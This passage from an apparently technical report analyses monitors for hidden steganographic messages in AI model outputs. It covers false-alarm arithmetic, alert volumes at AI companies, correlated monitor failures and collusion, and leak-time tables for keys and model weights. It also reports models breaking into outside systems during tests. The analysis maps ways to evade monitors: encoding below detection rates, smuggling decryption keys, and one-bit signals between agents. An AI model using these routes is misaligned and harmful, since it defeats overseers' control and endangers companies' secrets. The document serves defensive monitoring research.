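The detector therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine real ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the false ones alone take about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people.

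The same result follows from a formula for the odds that an alarm is real:

odds after the test = odds before the test × detection rate / false-positive rate

The odds that a response carries a payload are one to a million before the test. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, 0.9/0.0001 or 9,000, which gives nine real alarms for every 1,000 false ones. Catching every payload instead of nine in ten would hardly change this. To make half the alarms real, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1.1 million.

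A second test can do part of that work. Suppose it examines only the flagged responses, passes on 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. It then multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by another 0.9/0.01, or 90. About ten false alarms and eight real ones remain each day, so 45% are real. People can check them all in three hours, but the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%.

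### Alert volumes at AI companies

AI companies have published some figures on monitors that look for agent misbehaviour in general rather than for hidden messages. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and people examine what it flags.

According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or 46 a week, triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million sessions, one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The false-positive rate at that level can hardly have been higher than that, and it may have been much lower, since some alerts were justified.

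Anthropic's staff review a similar number. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for people to read. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports roughly 30 summaries a week.

The number of alarms a company can review limits the false-positive rate it can accept. If its staff can check 50 alarms a week and the service in the example sends 70 million responses in that time, the detector can flag at most one innocent response in 1.4 million.

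Anthropic also checked only a sample of some traffic, with coverage ranging from every response in one category of agent traffic to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, according to ai.rud.is. These rates may be outdated, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced an expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* describes a much larger search done in stages. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

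Those incidents consisted of seven test runs. If each run is one transcript, only about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed 1.5 million hours to read everything the scan flagged. Ten minutes is a low estimate for agent transcripts, since each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

An earlier search by Anthropic covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that contained the fourth incident. Later stages cannot review transcripts that the first scan misses, so it makes sense for that scan, which takes little compute, to flag too many.

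### Why a second test is rarely independent

A test that flags 1% of ordinary innocent text may flag far more of the innocent text that another monitor has found suspicious. For example, a list of part numbers has high perplexity, and a language model might also mistake it for a code. The next table shows how such shared errors affect the invented example if the second test confirms 90% of the real alarms.

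| False alarms the second test passes | False alarms left per day | Share of remaining alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 45% | 3 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 7.5% | 18 hours |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6% | 85 hours |

Using two different kinds of test should reduce the overlap in false alarms but may not remove it. Seed replay produces false alarms mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. Such ties are more common in open-ended writing, which may also be less probable under a language model than a routine answer is.

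The second test must also be able to detect the kind of hidden message that the first test flagged. Suppose seed replay flags a response whose sender hid a message while following the model's own probabilities. A language model that reads the text can't distinguish this response from an ordinary one, so if it confirms 1% of the false alarms, it also confirms only 1% of the real messages. The company would do better to replay the flagged response again on hardware that matches the original, which produces far fewer mismatches when there is no hidden message.

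Several monitors can also fail together because they read the same misleading explanation. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's security incidents. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. In an analysis covered by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that an agent's own account of its code also makes human review less independent.

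OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models as monitors, so a scheming model might have to report itself. The OpenAI employee who wrote *How we monitor internal coding agents* agreed in a discussion of the post that collusion was a concern, and said that several monitors, including older models, check every session.

The company can avoid assuming independence by sending innocent responses and responses with known payloads through every stage, then counting how many of each reach a person. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks remain flagged after the later filters. In the invented example, 81% of responses with payloads reach a reviewer, and 73% are identified if reviewers recognise nine in ten of those they see.

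### Making each alarm cheaper

A false alarm costs much less if no person has to look at it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the company could hold back a response that fails verification and generate a new one. If the check wrongly flags one token in 10,000, about 5% of innocent 500-token responses would need replacing, adding about 5% to the cost of generating text. But the company would have to check every response before sending it, which is slower and more expensive than replaying a sample later. It would also have to limit retries, or a compromised server could keep trying until a useful response passed.

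They also suggest slowing down each account or machine in proportion to the number of suspicious tokens it produces. The company could count these tokens under a pseudonym for each customer and change the pseudonyms regularly. Staff would look more closely only when a count exceeded a set limit, so fewer innocent customers would have their conversations read.

The company can also reduce the number of alarms by judging whole streams of responses. The accumulating monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm on a stream. With 1,000 servers and one stream per server, the company should expect at most ten false alarms over the monitors' entire run. If it recalibrates and restarts the monitors every month, it should expect at most ten a month. The alarms may come all at once if the servers share a calibration set, because one bound that is too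 low would affect them all.

### The methods side by side

The table compares results from the earlier sections. "Detected" means the monitor flagged at least nine in ten items with a payload, and "missed" means it flagged at most one in eight. Hidden rates are in bits per token. An empty cell means the study did not report a suitable figure, and an asterisk marks a figure not comparable with the others in its column.

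| Method | Access needed | Item flagged | False-positive rate | Lowest hidden rate detected | Highest hidden rate missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity score | Two related scoring models | Text of one to six sentences | | | | Shportko |
| Trained classifier | Labelled samples | Sentence | 3.3% to 22.5% | | | Bai and colleagues |
| Trained classifier | Labelled samples | Film review | | | 0.49* | Pang |
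| Rank test | Reference model and its probabilities | Audit of 100 responses | 5% | | | Zhu and colleagues |
| Seed replay, single tokens | Trusted copy of the model, logs with seeds | Token | 0.01% or 1%* | | 0.08* | Rinberg and colleagues |
| Seed replay, evidence added up | The same, plus innocent traffic for calibration | Stream of 250 responses | At most 1% | 0.026 | 0.046 | Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues |
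| Language model as monitor | A second model | Answer | At least 6%* | | 0.02* | Tailor and colleagues |
| Steganographic gap | A task and two readers | Batch of texts | | | | Anwar and colleagues |
| Paraphrasing | A trusted paraphraser | None | | | 0.012* | Roger and Greenblatt |

The asterisks have different reasons:

- Pang's classifiers did flag many reviews with a payload of 0.49 bits per token, but they separated payload-free model text from human writing just as well.
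- Rinberg and colleagues state their false-positive rate in two conflicting ways, and 0.08 is a calculated upper limit, not the rate of an actual attack.
- The rates for Tailor and colleagues are estimates from average scores for one model, and the hidden rate assumes answers of 200 tokens.
- Paraphrasing flags nothing, so 0.012 is the payload that survived it in tests with 2023 models.

Only Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues provide all three figures. The rate their monitor missed is higher than the rate it detected because the two rates come from different models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-32B.

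The false-positive rates also lead to very different workloads because the items tested differ so much in size. Suppose the invented service sends ten million responses a day, each 500 tokens long. Replaying the seed for every token, with a false-positive rate of one token in 10,000, would produce 500,000 false flags a day. A language model that wrongly flagged 6% of responses would produce 600,000. One rank test a day would raise a false alarm about every 20 days, but it might well miss a payload.

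### How long a secret takes to leak

Whether the remaining rate of hidden data matters depends on the size of the secret. The next table assumes a rate of 0.02 bits per token, which is what remains if one position in 50 allows a choice between two tokens. The last column assumes that the sender hides data in all the text of a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes, or about 250 billion tokens, a day.

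| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed | 500-token responses | Time using all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal | 1 | 50 | 1 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Password of eight random lower-case letters | 38 | 1,900 | 4 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 12,800 | 26 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 10-kilobyte document | 80,000 | 4 million | 8,000 | About 1.4 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte of customer records | 8 billion | 4 × 10¹¹ | 800 million | 1.6 days |
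| 1 terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 800 billion | 4.4 years |

This is strong protection for weights. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model may have lost its value by the time a thief has spent months or years reconstructing it. The thief could finish sooner by accepting a less accurate copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces a terabyte of weights to 250 gigabytes and shortens the theft to about 1.1 years.

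The thief's accomplice also has to receive the text. If the company limits each account to a million tokens a day, 10,000 accounts together would need about 110 years to collect the full terabyte. The same limit would not prevent the theft of an encryption key, because one account could receive the necessary 12,800 tokens in a day.

Suppose an account receives 100 responses of 500 tokens a day. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking through it within a year, the company would have to hold the hidden rate below about 0.000014 bits per token. That is roughly 1,400 times lower than the rate in the table, and far below anything the methods above have detected.

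Detection also comes too late to protect small secrets. When the attacker on Qwen3-32B sent 0.026 bits per token, about 980 bits had left the server by the accumulating monitor's median alarm time. That is enough for nearly four keys but only about one eight-billionth of a terabyte. An alarm at that point can still stop the theft of a model, but the company would have to replace any stolen keys.

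A small leak can be enough to steal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of a model from a less protected system and then only has to smuggle out the decryption key. At this rate, the key fits in 26 responses, compared with 800 billion for the weights themselves. Limiting the rate of hidden data from the model's server therefore protects the weights only if the company also guards its backups and keeps the keys where that server cannot read them.

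Short-lived credentials can help when an agent writes little. At 0.02 bits per token, an agent that writes ten 500-token responses an hour can leak at most 100 bits in that time. A random 256-bit credential that lasts an hour would expire before the agent could leak all of it. A busy server could leak the same credential in a fraction of a second.

Expiry does not help against a signal between two agents, because the signal need not contain a secret. If the agents have agreed on two plans in advance, one bit is enough to choose between them. Paraphrasing would not remove a signal carried by the meaning, so the company might have to keep the agents from reading each other's text, which would also end any legitimate cooperation between them.
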